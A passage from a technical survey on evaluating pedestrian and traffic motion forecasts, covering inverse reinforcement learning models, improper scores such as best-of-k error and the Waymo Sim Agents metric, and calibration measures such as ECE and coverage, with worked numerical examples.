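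A Markov motion model could not transfer to a new scene, because its counts are tied to particular cells. But the transfer test, like the main test, has no score for a planner that considers only travel time. Such a planner has no scene preferences to learn, so it would transfer without loss, and the table doesn't show how much better the learned rewards are than this baseline. The transfer results also include only distances, so it's unclear whether the model's probabilities were as good in the new scene.

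### Working out where someone is going

In a further test, Kitani and colleagues withheld the destination from the model. The candidate destinations were points all around the edge of the scene for people departing from a car or walking through, and the corners of the detected cars' outlines for people approaching a car. As the model received more of the tracker's detections, it updated the probability of each candidate and sampled paths accordingly.

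For most activities, the distance between the sampled and real paths was close to its minimum after about 30% of the detections. Kitani and colleagues conclude that a third of a walk is enough to forecast the rest. This is encouraging, but the list of candidate destinations depended on the activity, which gave the model a large hint. A system using live video would also have to infer whether the person was approaching a car or walking past it. As in the taxi study, the score is a distance, so it doesn't directly test the probability the model assigned to the true destination.

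A model that predicts paths well may still be poor at inferring destinations. Gaurav and Ziebart (2019), in *Discriminatively Learning Inverse Optimal Control Models for Predicting Human Intentions*, warn that training for the likelihood of the path can worsen predictions of the goal. Suppose a person is heading for the car, but the car and the gate were equally likely destinations at the outset. One model gives the observed steps a probability of 0.5 for either destination. Another gives them 0.3 if the person is heading for the car and 0.03 if heading for the gate. The first has the better path likelihood, but it leaves the probability that the person is heading for the car at 50%, while the second raises it to 91%. Gaurav and Ziebart therefore train MaxEnt to maximise the likelihood of the goal, and report better goal predictions for pointing movements and for everyday activities in the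 CAD-120 data set.

### Other people and learned features

Kitani and colleagues' model covers only the fixed surroundings, but pedestrians also step aside for one another. *Forecasting Interactive Dynamics of Pedestrians with Fictitious Play* (2016) extends the MaxEnt model to this case. Fictitious play is an idea from game theory in which each player responds to a forecast of what the others will do, based on their behaviour so far. The extended model makes a MaxEnt forecast for each pedestrian that takes into account the forecasts for the others. Because the features change as people move, the program has to recompute every pedestrian's policy in each forecasting period, whereas a fixed scene needs only one backward pass per destination.

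Other researchers replaced the weighted sum of features with a neural network, so that the reward can depend on combinations of features. *Inverse reinforcement learning for autonomous navigation via differentiable semantic mapping and planning* (2021) applies this to a vehicle in CARLA, a driving simulator. One part of the model labels the cells of a map, and another turns the labels into costs. The model learned to assign higher costs to sidewalks than to roads, the opposite of what a pedestrian model should learn.

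That study uses both of Kitani and colleagues' scores, but in different towns. The new model had the best log-likelihood and accuracy in a simulated town used for validation. The modified Hausdorff distance and the share of successful trips come from a second town that the model had not seen. So here too, the test in a new place measures where the model goes but does not check its probabilities. Adding the labels made the features more detailed, but it made an existing method, MaxEnt with a neural network reward, perform worse.

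The staircase effect comes from the grid, so a neural network doesn't remove it. *Trajectory Forecasts in Unknown Environments Conditioned on Grid-Based Plans* keeps the grid for planning and uses the plans to guide forecasts of continuous motion.

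## Scoring forecasts of continuous motion

The grid models predict which cells a pedestrian will cross. A self-driving car also needs to know where people and vehicles will be at particular moments. Many newer models therefore predict trajectories, which give exact positions at fixed intervals, such as every tenth of a second for the next eight seconds.

### Densities and units

If a position can take any value, every exact position has a probability of zero, so a model instead gives each position a density, which is probability per unit of area. Multiplying the density by the area of a small patch gives the approximate probability that the person is in that patch. The held-out log-likelihood is the average logarithm of the density at the observed positions.

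Log densities can be positive, and they have no upper limit. Suppose a model predicts a pedestrian's position one second ahead with a Gaussian (a bell curve) that has a standard deviation of 0.5 m in each direction. If the pedestrian ends up exactly at its centre, the density is 1/(2π × 0.5²) = 0.64 per square metre, and its logarithm is −0.45. With a standard deviation of 0.1 m, the density is 15.9 and its logarithm is 2.77. For someone standing still at a kerb, a standard deviation of 1 mm gives a log density of 12, and narrower predictions score higher still. A few such people can raise the average score enough to hide poor forecasts for everyone who moves. Adding a small, known amount of random noise to every recorded position prevents this by limiting how high the average score can go.

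The score also depends on the units. A square metre contains 10,000 square centimetres, so switching from metres to centimetres lowers the log density of each position by ln(10,000) = 9.21. For a trajectory of 12 positions, the total falls by 110.5 nats, although the forecast is the same. The difference between two models' scores doesn't depend on the units, as long as both models use the same ones.

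Another problem with MaxEnt is that, for continuous motion, the designer has to choose a variable to measure paths by, such as speed or arrival time, and the choice affects every density. On a road network, a reward of zero gives every path the same probability, but continuous motion has no single equivalent. Suppose someone walks ten metres at between 1 and 2 metres per second, and every way of doing so has a reward of zero. The chance of a speed above 1.5 metres per second is 50% if the model spreads probability evenly over speeds, but 33% if it spreads probability evenly over arrival times between 5 and 10 seconds.

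### A Gaussian around the observed trajectory

The partition function Z becomes an integral over all possible trajectories:

Z = ∫ exp(reward(trajectory)) d(trajectory)

An eight-second trajectory with ten positions per second and two coordinates per position has 160 dimensions, so trying ten values of each coordinate would take 10¹⁶⁰ evaluations. A backward pass over a grid of states avoids listing the trajectories, but the state must include speed and direction as well as position, and the number of grid cells grows exponentially with the number of state variables.

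The integral has an exact solution if the reward is quadratic and the motion follows linear equations, because the distribution is then Gaussian. Levine and Koltun (2012), in *Continuous Inverse Optimal Control with Locally Optimal Examples*, extend this to other rewards by fitting a Gaussian around each demonstration, a technique known as the Laplace approximation. They replace the total reward near the observed actions with a quadratic that has the same slope and curvature, which gives

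ln P ≈ ½ gᵀH⁻¹g + ½ ln|−H| − (d/2) ln 2π

Here g is the slope of the total reward with respect to each action, H is the matrix of second derivatives (the curvature), and d is the number of action values. The score is high when the observed trajectory is near the top of a steep peak in the reward.

For example, suppose a cyclist chooses a distance of x metres from the kerb, the reward is −2(x − 1)², and the observed distance is 1.5 m. At that distance, the reward's slope is −2 and its curvature is −4, so the log density is −0.50 + 0.69 − 0.92 = −0.73. Apart from rounding, this is exact because the reward is quadratic.

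Now suppose the reward has a second peak, for cyclists who pass a parked car on the other side. This peak has the same shape as the first but is far from it and 3 units higher. Most of the probability then lies near the second peak, so the exact log density at 1.5 m falls to −3.77. The approximation still gives −0.73 because it uses only the reward close to the observed point.

Levine and Koltun point out that a skilled driver may execute every turn perfectly but take a poor route overall, and their method can still learn from the turns. In a navigation test with demonstrations of this kind, their method converged to the correct behaviour, but ordinary MaxEnt did not.

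However, the approximation isn't a proper scoring rule for held-out data. If a reward has ten equal peaks, the approximation gives each peak the density it would have if it were the only one, so the total probability is about 10 instead of 1. A model can therefore add peaks in the wrong places without lowering its score. *Energy-Based Continuous Inverse Optimal Control* (2019) also calls the approximation's accuracy questionable for complex cost functions.

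Levine and Koltun knew the true reward in their simulated tasks and measured how much of it an agent lost by following the learned one. For people driving in a simulator, they compared summary statistics with those of held-out demonstrations. The learned aggressive driver averaged 158.1 km/h and the human 158.2. The speeds matched less closely for tailgating, at 97.5 km/h for the learned driver and 115.3 for the human. Such averages can agree even if the model predicts individual trajectories badly, and Levine and Koltun didn't report a held-out likelihood.

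### Sampling smooth curves

Random sampling can replace the integral during fitting. In *Feature-Based Prediction of Trajectories for Socially Compliant Navigation*, Kuderer, Kretzschmar and colleagues (2012) predict how pedestrians make way for each other and report better results than the popular social forces model, which treats people as particles that attract and repel. This line of work greatly reduces the number of dimensions by representing a trajectory as a spline, a smooth curve determined by a few control points.

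Fitting requires the model's expected feature counts, and averaging over trajectories sampled from the model gives an estimate of them. Markov chain Monte Carlo can sample these trajectories without computing the normalizing constant Z. It starts with one trajectory, proposes changes, and accepts or rejects each change based on the ratio of the new trajectory's probability to the old one's. Z cancels in this ratio, leaving only the exponentiated rewards.

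A sampling chain that makes small changes to a trajectory rarely switches from passing a person on the left to passing on the right, because the trajectories in between would go through the person. *Socially Compliant Mobile Robot Navigation via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, by Kretzschmar, Spies and colleagues, therefore uses a mixture distribution that treats the choice of side as a discrete decision and also describes the natural variation among trajectories. *Diversity in Action* (2020) notes that sampling methods generally have to solve a full reinforcement learning problem at every stage of the fitting, and uses the Gaussian approximation instead.

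The samples are enough to fit the weights, but a held-out likelihood requires a separate estimate of Z, so the likelihood is approximate at best. An estimate of Z that is right on average still makes the score too high on average. Suppose the true Z is 1, and the estimate is 0.1 nine times out of ten and 9.1 otherwise. The mean estimate is 1, but the mean of its logarithm is −1.85. Since the score subtracts ln Z, it is 1.85 nats too high on average. More samples reduce this error, but the score may still unfairly favor a model whose Z is harder to estimate.

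### Grid plans and invertible models

In *Trajectory Forecasts in Unknown Environments Conditioned on Grid-Based Plans*, Deo and Trivedi avoid the integral by applying the reward only to a coarse grid. Their model learns one reward for crossing each cell and another for ending there, so it needs no preset destination. A backward pass gives MaxEnt probabilities for plans on the grid. A neural network then turns each sampled plan into a timed trajectory, using the person's or vehicle's recent motion. The model groups these trajectories into k clusters and outputs one trajectory per cluster.

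The grid plans have a likelihood, but the final trajectories don't. Deo and Trivedi score them by best-of-k error, which is the distance from the real trajectory to the closest of k predicted ones. They also tested a version that copies moves on the grid without learning a reward, and one with no grid plans at all:

| Version | Best-of-20 error, campus scenes (pixels) | Best-of-10 error, city driving (metres) | Predicted points off the road, city driving |
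|---|---|---|---|
| Learned reward | 10.97 | 1.16 | 3% |
| Copied moves, no reward | 11.56 | 1.15 | 4% |
| No grid plans | 12.17 | 1.27 | 10% |

In the campus data, the test scenes were not used in training. The plans clearly improve the forecasts, but most of that improvement remains without a learned reward.

Invertible models give an exact held-out likelihood. R2P2, which Rhinehart, Kitani and Vernaza introduced in 2018, generates each new position from the previous ones:

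next position = predicted position + spread × random noise

Given the real trajectory, we can solve this equation for the noise at each step. The density of the trajectory is the density of that noise divided by the spreads. In one dimension, if the predicted position is 2.0 m, the spread is 0.5 m and the real position is 2.5 m, the noise is 1. With standard Gaussian noise, the log density is −0.5 − 0.92 + 0.69 = −0.73. Adding these values over all steps gives the score for the whole trajectory without computing Z.

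R2P2's probabilities come from a network instead of a reward, a drawback it shares with adversarial IRL. In training, R2P2 adds a penalty to the usual log-loss for generated trajectories that go to implausible places, and this penalty is the nearest thing it has to a learned cost.

### Best-of-k error

Many forecasting studies report best-of-k error because it doesn't penalize a model for including plausible trajectories that the person didn't take. If a model predicts both a left turn and a right turn, only the prediction closer to the person's actual path counts. The usual version, minADE, averages the distance between predicted and actual positions over all time steps.

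The score isn't proper. Suppose 90% of pedestrians go to exit A and 10% to exit B, ten metres away. The model draws k predictions at random from its own probabilities, and the error is zero if any of them names the right exit and ten metres otherwise. If the model gives A a probability of q, the expected error is

10 × [0.9 × (1 − q)ᵏ + 0.1 × qᵏ]

| Probability given to A | Error, k = 1 (metres) | Error, k = 5 | Error, k = 20 | Expected log-likelihood |
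|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | −∞ |
| 90% (true) | 1.80 | 0.59 | 0.12 | −0.325 |
| 63% | 3.96 | 0.16 | under 0.001 | −0.515 |
| 50% | 5.00 | 0.31 | under 0.001 | −0.693 |

Suppose a person takes path A 90% of the time and path B the other 10%, and a forecast is scored only on the closest of its guesses. With one guess, the best strategy is to always guess A. With five, it is to guess A with a probability of about 63%, because further guesses at A add little once one guess is A. With five guesses, even choosing between the paths by coin toss gives about half the expected error of using the true probabilities.

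*Analyzing the Variety Loss in the Context of Probabilistic Trajectory Prediction* (Thiede and Brahma, 2019) analyses forecasts of continuous positions scored by the distance from the real outcome to the nearest of many samples. In one dimension, the expected distance is roughly inversely proportional to the number of samples times the model's density at that outcome. Minimising its average over real outcomes gives a model density proportional to the square root of the true density. A place that people visit nine times as often as another therefore gets only three times the density, and a Gaussian forecast is 1.41 times too wide.

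The proof covers one dimension. In d dimensions, the distance to the nearest sample shrinks more slowly as samples accumulate, and the same argument gives the true density raised to the power d/(d + 1), which is closer to the true density than the one-dimensional result. This result holds only with very many samples. In Thiede and Brahma's ten-dimensional simulation, powers near one half did best even with few samples.

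The same distortion appeared in a model of highway traffic trained on best-of-100 error. If the model's densities are square roots of the true ones, squaring them should improve the likelihood. The best single power for all three time steps was 2.00, and squaring raised the held-out log-likelihood by 0.20, 0.33 and 0.38 nats at the three steps. Squaring also helped Social-GAN, a well-known pedestrian model, at the first two time steps but failed after that, probably because the model gave too little density to the places people actually went.

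Deo and Trivedi warn that a model can get a low best-of-k error by guessing widely, even if many of its guesses are impossible. In their comparison on city driving, two models had the same best-of-five error, 1.63 m, but one placed 8% of its predicted points off the road and the other 38%. They therefore report the off-road share as well. Thiede and Brahma also accept best-of-k error, since it tests whole trajectories, but they recommend reporting a log-likelihood beside it.

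### Density estimates from samples

Many models can generate trajectories but can't calculate their probability densities. Kernel density estimation approximates the density from generated trajectories by placing a small bump, usually a Gaussian, on each sample and averaging the bumps. The width of the bumps is called the bandwidth.

The bandwidth can decide which model wins. Suppose a pedestrian ends up at 0 m on a line. One model's samples are at 0.5 and 0.6 m, and another's are at 0.1 and 3.0 m. Their log densities at 0 m are:

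| Bandwidth | Samples at 0.5 and 0.6 m | Samples at 0.1 and 3.0 m |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 m | −11.81 | 0.19 |
| 0.5 m | −0.83 | −0.94 |
| 1.0 m | −1.07 | −1.61 |

More samples reduce this sensitivity. Thiede and Brahma draw 1,000 samples per forecast, place bumps on 700 of them, and choose the bandwidth that gives the other 300 the highest likelihood. This choice is fair because it doesn't use the real outcome.

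However, a fixed bandwidth rewards overconfidence even with unlimited samples, because the bumps widen every forecast. Suppose real positions have a standard deviation of 0.5 m and the bandwidth is also 0.5 m. If the samples come from the true distribution, the estimate has a standard deviation of 0.71 m and an expected score of −0.82. If all the samples are at the centre, the estimate matches the true distribution exactly and has a better expected score of −0.73.

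The method also needs far too many samples to estimate the density of a whole trajectory, so Thiede and Brahma estimate a separate density for each time step. This ignores the connections between steps. If half of all pedestrians pass a car on the left and half on the right, a model whose samples jump between the two sides at every step can get a perfect score. This matters less if the car needs only a forecast of which places will be occupied at each moment.

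### How Waymo scores simulated traffic

The best-known benchmark that uses approximate likelihood is *The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge* (Montali, Lambert and colleagues, 2023), from the self-driving car company Waymo. It is meant to encourage realistic simulated traffic for testing such cars. An entrant receives a map and about one second of recorded movement, and simulates the next eight seconds 32 times for up to 128 vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians. These road users must react to one another as the simulation runs. The test set has 44,920 scenes.

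Entrants submit only samples, so Waymo can't calculate exact likelihoods. The benchmark instead reduces each trajectory to simpler measures, such as speed, acceleration, distance to the nearest object, collisions and leaving the road. For each measure, the scoring program:

1. builds a histogram of the simulated values, pooled over the 32 simulations and all time steps;
2. finds the probability that the histogram gives to the real value at each step;
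3. takes the geometric mean of these probabilities over time;
4. averages the results over scenes and measures, with extra weight on collisions and leaving the road.

Pooling over time lets a simulated car brake a second earlier than the real one without a large penalty. It also means that even a perfect copy of the real trajectory scores below 1, because a car that speeds up has speeds in many bins. Under the 2023 rules, 32 copies of the real future scored 0.722. The current rules, described on Waymo's *Sim Agents* page, add a measure of running red lights and change some of the other measures, so newer scores aren't comparable with that figure.

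In 2023, models with lower best-of-32 errors tended to score higher, but the two measures sometimes ranked models differently. One entry had an error of 2.05 m and a score of 0.533, while a baseline that repeated its most likely forecast 32 times had a larger error, 2.50 m, but a better score, 0.575.

### Current scores and learned rewards

Waymo's *Challenges* page lists no formal competition for 2026, but the leaderboards remain open. Hwang, Om and colleagues (2026) hold the highest score, 0.7878, with the model in *Flow-ERD*, which turns random noise into actions suited to each type of road user. They train it first on recorded traffic, then on its own simulations to keep small errors from building up. The second stage resembles MaxEnt with the log density of real traffic as the reward. A reward scale below 1 keeps the model from dropping rarer behaviour.

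Several of the closest competing methods use rewards more directly. *DecompGAIL* (2025) trains a discriminator to tell simulated traffic from real traffic and uses its output as the reward. *Advancing Multi-agent Traffic Simulation via R1-Style Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2025) presents SMART-R1, which uses the Waymo score as the reward, as does *RLFTSim* (2026). *AutoWorld* (2026) only imitates recorded traffic. *Controllable Sim Agents with Behavior Latents* (2026) lets the user adjust behaviour through rewards.

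| Model | Source of the training signal | Waymo score |
|---|---|---|
| Flow-ERD | Recorded traffic, then its own simulations | 0.7878 |
| AutoWorld | Recorded traffic | 0.7865 |
| DecompGAIL | Reward learned by a discriminator | 0.7864 |
| SMART-R1 | Waymo score as reward | 0.7858 |
| RLFTSim | Waymo score as reward | 0.7857 |
| Controllable simulator | Recorded traffic, with adjustable rewards | 0.7145 |
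| Constant velocity | None | 0.3985 |

Of these, DecompGAIL is the closest to IRL because it learns its reward from recorded behaviour. AutoWorld matches its score without any reward, so a score at this level is not evidence that a model has learned what drivers want. SMART-R1 and RLFTSim don't infer their reward from drivers. They train on the test's own score, which makes that score weaker evidence of realism in other respects.

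*Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) tests driving models trained mainly in traffic with copies of themselves. They score 0.68 without regularisation and 0.725 with it. A model trained on 52 days of human driving scores 0.755 but collides more often.

### What the Waymo score rewards

Hwang and colleagues object that the benchmark compares each set of simulations with a single recorded future, so it can't distinguish a model that fits that future from one that covers all the plausible ones. They propose also measuring how much the simulations differ from one another. One recorded future per scene would be enough with a proper score, which favours the true probabilities when averaged over many scenes. But the Waymo score is improper because it averages probabilities, rather than their logarithms, over scenes.

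Collisions show the effect most clearly. Suppose 10% of vehicles collide in a certain kind of scene. A simulator with the right collision rate averages 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82 on this measure, while one that never produces a collision gets 0.90. Montali and colleagues noticed that several entrants had designed their models to avoid collisions, and warned that this could remove some of the rare events that a realistic simulator should include. The score does reward some variety on other measures. In one comparison, 32 varied forecasts scored 11% higher than 32 identical ones.

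In *How to think about human-likeness in the age of autonomy*, Cornelisse criticises the weighting of the current score, in which collisions and leaving the road each account for 25% and each count only once per simulation. Cornelisse took 32 simulations that copied the real trajectories and added one collision to each, and the score fell from 0.82 to 0.57. Putting a collision at every time step of a single simulation barely changed the score.

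Errors in the data make this worse. In 5,000 scenes from the training set, 4.2% of the recorded trajectories contained a collision and 16.3% left the road. Cornelisse attributes nearly all the collisions to labelling errors, since the recordings show ordinary driving. A hypothetical driver who copied the real trajectories but never collided or left the road scored only 0.72, which would rank 35th of 36 on the leaderboard. That ranking is approximate because the leaderboard uses different scenes.

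The benchmark's purpose answers part of this criticism. Montali and colleagues set out to match the behaviour of real traffic, including its distracted drivers, and a simulator whose drivers never made mistakes would be a poor test for a self-driving car. But that doesn't justify rewarding models for reproducing collisions that never happened and appear in the data only because of labelling errors. Five leading models score within 0.0021 of one another, so some of the differences between them may reflect how well they reproduce errors in the labels.

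The score also covers only the self-driving car and a selected group of other road users. *Bridging Local Observation and Global Simulation in Closed-Loop Traffic Modeling* (2026) therefore adds a second test that counts collisions, off-road driving and traffic violations among all moving road users.

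## Checking whether predicted probabilities match frequencies

A miscalibrated model can have a better log-likelihood than a calibrated one. Suppose every junction in a city has two exits. Drivers take the usual exit 90% of the time at half of the junctions and 60% of the time at the other half. One model gives the usual exit a probability of 75% everywhere. It is calibrated, since drivers take the usual exit on 75% of all turns, and it scores −0.562 per turn. Another model gives the usual exit a probability of 97% at the more predictable junctions and 70% at the others. Both figures are too high, but this model scores higher, at −0.537 per turn, because it distinguishes between the two kinds of junction.

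### Splitting the score into three parts

We can separate these effects by grouping the turns according to the predicted probability p. Let w be a group's share of all turns, o the frequency of the usual exit in that group, and ō its frequency over all turns. Then

average log-loss = H(ō) − Σ w × D(o, ō) + Σ w × D(o, p)

Here H(ō) is the entropy of a choice with probabilities ō and 1 − ō, and D(o, p) is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the extra log-loss from predicting p when the frequency is o.

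H(ō) is the uncertainty. It depends only on the drivers, so no model can change it. The sum of D(o, ō) is the resolution, which is large if the model's groups differ in how often drivers take the usual exit. The sum of D(o, p) is the miscalibration, which is zero if every group's predicted probability equals its observed frequency.

The formula follows from the proof that log-likelihood is a proper score. Within a group, the average loss is H(o) + D(o, p). Averaging H(o) over the groups gives H(ō) minus the resolution.

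| Probabilities given to the usual exit | Uncertainty | Resolution | Miscalibration | Log-loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% everywhere | 0.562 | 0 | 0 | 0.562 |
| 97% or 70% | 0.562 | 0.063 | 0.038 | 0.537 |
| 90% or 60% | 0.562 | 0.063 | 0 | 0.499 |

Resolution lowers the overconfident model's loss by 0.063, and miscalibration raises it by 0.038. Correcting the model's probabilities would lower its loss to 0.499. To go lower, a model would need features that better separate the turns, such as the driver's destination.

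The Brier loss splits the same way, with squared differences in place of D. Both formulas are exact only if all the predictions in a group are equal.

### Drawing a reliability curve

A reliability curve shows at which probabilities a model is overconfident or underconfident. For turns, the procedure is:

1. record the probability that the model gave to its most likely exit on each held-out turn;
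2. sort the turns into groups with similar probabilities;
3. calculate each group's average probability and the share of its turns on which the driver took the predicted exit;
4. plot the share against the average probability.

A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal, apart from sampling error. Points below the diagonal indicate overconfidence.

Suppose a model gives its predicted exit a probability of 0.9 on 1,000 turns, and drivers take that exit on 840 of them. The point lies at 0.84, which is 0.06 below the diagonal. If the turns are independent, the 95% confidence interval for the true frequency runs from 0.816 to 0.861, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap. With only ten turns and eight correct predictions, the interval would run from 0.49 to 0.94, which is too wide to show whether the model is well calibrated.

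This overconfidence is hard to notice in a log-likelihood. The average log-likelihood of the 1,000 turns is −0.457 with a stated probability of 0.9, and would be −0.440 with 0.84. The difference is only 0.017 nats per turn, but it adds up to about half a nat over a trip with 30 choices.

*EGT* (2026) predicts whether a simulated robot will manage to follow a given path. In the group with the highest predictions, the model predicted certain success and the robot succeeded 99.2% of the time. That gap is under one percentage point, but if the predictions were exactly 1, a single failure would make the log-loss infinite. The gap is wider in the group with the lowest predictions, where the average prediction was 6.6% but the robot succeeded 21.3% of the time (confidence interval 12.9% to 33.1%).

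### Expected calibration error

Expected calibration error (ECE) summarises the curve in one number. It is the average gap between predicted probability and observed frequency, weighted by the size of each group:

ECE = Σ w × |o − p|

The ECE depends on how we group the turns. Suppose the model also gives a probability of 0.8 on another 1,000 turns, and is right on 860 of them. If each set of 1,000 turns has its own group, both gaps are 0.06, so the ECE is 0.06. If one group contains all 2,000 turns, its average prediction and observed frequency are both 0.85, so the ECE is zero.

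Very small groups cause the opposite problem. If a perfectly calibrated model gives a probability of 0.9 on 1,000 turns and we divide these into 100 groups of ten, the expected ECE is about 0.07. Chance alone produces a larger ECE here than real overconfidence did in the earlier example. *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (2026) therefore proposes a measure that researchers can estimate from a small sample and that reflects how much a wrong probability matters to someone using it to make a decision.

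The ECE also depends on which probabilities go into the calculation. Suppose a model always gives one of 50 possible destinations a 90% probability and divides the rest equally among the others, but its top choice is right only half the time. The ECE for the top choice is 0.40. If we include the probabilities of all 50 destinations, the ECE falls to 0.016, because the other 49 have predicted probabilities and observed frequencies close to zero, so the gaps between them are small.

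A model can have an ECE of zero and still make errors that cancel within a group. *Understanding Model Calibration* (2025) describes a stricter standard, human-uncertainty calibration, which requires the predicted probabilities to match how often people choose each option in each case. The survey of 21 Pittsburgh students would allow a rough check of this, because all the students chose among the same routes. With GPS records, researchers can usually check only groups of trips.

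### What the taxi scores reveal

Ziebart and colleagues report an accuracy of 93.2% and a log-likelihood of −0.201 for MaxEnt with context on 55,725 taxi turns. Suppose a model with the same accuracy gave its predicted exit the same probability c every time. At junctions with two exits, its average score would be

0.932 ln c + 0.068 ln(1 − c)

This is highest at c = 0.932, where it equals −0.248. Junctions with more exits can't raise this limit, because the model has to divide the remaining 6.8% among several exits. MaxEnt scored better, at −0.201, so it must have given its predictions higher probabilities on turns it was more likely to get right.

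The same calculation helps explain why two of the models tested on the taxi data had equal log-likelihoods but different accuracies:

| Model | Accuracy | Best score with constant confidence | Actual score | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Markov, last two roads | 86.0% | −0.405 | −0.319 | 0.086 |
| Action-based, general road features | 88.8% | −0.351 | −0.319 | 0.032 |
| MaxEnt without context | 91.0% | −0.303 | −0.240 | 0.063 |
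| MaxEnt with context | 93.2% | −0.248 | −0.201 | 0.047 |

The Markov model makes more errors than the action-based model but gains more from varying its confidence. This gain is resolution minus miscalibration, or slightly less at junctions with more than two exits. The action-based model's small gain could therefore mean that its confidence varied little, or that it was badly calibrated.

MaxEnt's score doesn't show that it was calibrated either. Both of the following imaginary models have an accuracy of 93.2% and a log-likelihood of −0.201 at junctions with two exits:

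| Model | Share of turns | Predicted probability | Observed frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated | 76% | 98% | 98% |
| | 24% | 78% | 78% |
| Overconfident | 85% | 98% | 98% |
| | 15% | 87% | 66% |

A reliability curve would distinguish them, and 55,725 turns would have been enough to draw one. But the two 2008 taxi papers, Ratliff and colleagues' 2009 paper, and Kitani and colleagues' pedestrian study don't include one.

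Later work has often left out this check too. The survey *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (2025) says calibration has received far less attention than methods for estimating uncertainty. In *Goal-Oriented Pedestrian Motion Prediction*, Wu, Ruenz and colleagues (2023) learned a reward for pedestrians and scored their model by log-loss, distance, the share of predictions off the path, and how well it identified people about to cross the road, none of which measures calibration.

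One of their tests suggests why this check would have been useful. They added random errors of about 15 cm to the recorded positions, which made the tracks as rough as those in their other data sets. The geometric-mean probability that a neural network with no learned reward gave to the pedestrian's actual cell one second ahead then fell from 33% to 5%. For the model with the learned reward, it fell only from 17% to 10%. The network was probably overconfident about noisy data, but its predicted positions also became less accurate, and the log-loss combines both effects.

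### Coverage for continuous motion

For continuous motion, researchers can check coverage, which is how often a predicted region contains the person's real position. A 90% region should contain it 90% of the time.

If the forecast is a Gaussian with the same standard deviation σ in each direction, the region is a circle, and the probability that the person is within a distance r of the centre is

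1 − exp(−r²/(2σ²))

A forecast with a standard deviation of 0.5 m has a 90% region with a radius of 1.07 m. If people's real positions have a standard deviation of 0.7 m around the same centre, that circle contains them only 69% of the time. Repeating the calculation for other confidence levels gives the forecast's reliability curve.

Coverage alone doesn't show whether a forecast is useful. A forecaster whose predicted region is the whole square nine times out of ten, and empty the tenth time, has exactly 90% coverage. Researchers therefore also need to report the size of the regions.

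*Rethinking Gaussian Trajectory Predictors* (Cheraghi Pouria, Golchoubian and Driggs-Campbell, 2026) measured coverage on standard recordings of pedestrians at four locations. The models received 3.2 seconds of movement and predicted the next 4.8 seconds. The table gives the approximate coverage of Social-LSTM, a neural network trained on log-loss, within one, two and three standard deviations. A correct Gaussian forecast would cover 39%, 86% and 99% of actual positions.

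| Location | One standard deviation | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETH | 43% | 67% | 82% |
| Hotel | 50% | 72% | 84% |
| Zara | 67% | 88% | 95% |
| University | 55% | 88% | 97% |

At every location, more people than predicted are near the predicted centre, and more than predicted are far from it. Multiplying the spread by one number can't correct both errors, because narrower forecasts would fix the inner region but make the outer one worse. A single Gaussian probably has the wrong shape, since most people walk on as before while a few stop or turn.

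Cheraghi Pouria and colleagues say log-loss tends to produce forecasts that are too narrow or too wide. By contrast, Hetzel, Turacan and colleagues (2026), in *DD-MDN*, train on log-loss because it is strictly proper, and expect this to produce calibrated forecasts without a later correction. A proper score favours the true distribution only on average, and only if the model can represent that distribution. A single Gaussian often can't, and a network fitted to a small data set can learn to predict errors as small as those on its training data. Cheraghi Pouria and colleagues report overfitting on the ETH recordings.

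Hetzel and colleagues compared a mixture of Gaussians, which can have several peaks, with six models designed mainly for a low best-of-k error. Their reliability score measures how closely stated confidence levels match observed frequencies, and a perfect score is 100%.

| Data | Other models | Hetzel and colleagues' model |
|---|---|---|
| ETH and UCY pedestrians | 84.4%, 85.9% | 91.8% |
| Stanford drone recordings | 83.4%, 87.6% | 94.3% |
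| inD, German road junctions | 85.8%, 89.2% | 98.3% |

On the ETH and UCY recordings, the three models' average best-of-20 errors were only 0.19 to 0.21 m, so models with similar errors can differ considerably in calibration. The accuracy-focused models tended to be overconfident, although Thiede and Brahma's theory predicts that training on best-of-k error makes forecasts too wide. The theory assumes that training finds the best possible distribution, and their test on Social-GAN suggested that real networks can miss places people go. Hetzel and colleagues used kernel density estimation for models without a density, but this is unlikely to have caused the overconfidence because it widens forecasts.

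### Does calibration help a robot?

Cheraghi Pouria and colleagues also tested whether better coverage improves a robot's path through a crowd. They trained four networks twice, once with log-loss and once with a new loss that combines the error of the predicted centre with the gap between actual and correct coverage. They then placed a simulated robot among the recorded pedestrians in 268 scenarios.

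The new loss reduced the average coverage gap in 15 of the 16 combinations of network and location. The robot reached its goal more often in ten combinations, less often in five and equally often in one. In one case on the ETH recordings, its success rate rose from 80% to 91% even though the average forecast error rose from 1.14 to 3.25 m. But the robot took about twice as long, so the benefit may have come partly from extra caution. The pedestrians were recorded, so they couldn't react to the robot as real pedestrians would.

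### Calibrated steps can give miscalibrated paths

Suppose a forecast gives a region for each of 12 time steps, and each region contains the person 90% of the time. If the errors at different steps were independent, all 12 regions would contain the person only 28% of the time. If the person was always either inside all 12 regions or outside all of them, the figure would be 90%. Coverage at each step is the same in both cases, so it doesn't determine how often the regions contain the whole trajectory.

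A model can also match the frequency of turns at every junction but give the wrong probabilities for whole routes. Suppose half of all drivers turn left at two successive junctions and the other half turn right at both. A model that ignores the first turn when predicting the second gives each exit 50% at both junctions, which matches the frequencies exactly. But it gives each of the four possible paths 25%, when two of them each occur half the time and the other two never occur.

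Hetzel and colleagues calibrate their forecasts only per time step. Their model also produces whole trajectories, but they weight these at 0.05 in training, compared with 1 for the individual time steps, because a larger weight can harm per-step calibration.

Good calibration on individual predictions also does not guarantee good calibration on events that combine them. *CoSel* (2026) tested a driving model on 5,962 frames from simulated towns. When the model used detections from both the car and roadside units, its ECE was 0.008 for the probabilities of other road users' possible movements, but 0.073 for the risk that a trajectory of the car would hit someone. Among trajectories with a predicted risk of 35%, 24% hit someone, and among those with a predicted risk of 75%, 57% did, so the model overestimated the risk in this range. But 2.9% of the trajectories with a predicted risk of zero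 also hit someone, and a planner would take no precautions for these.

### Rescaling the reward

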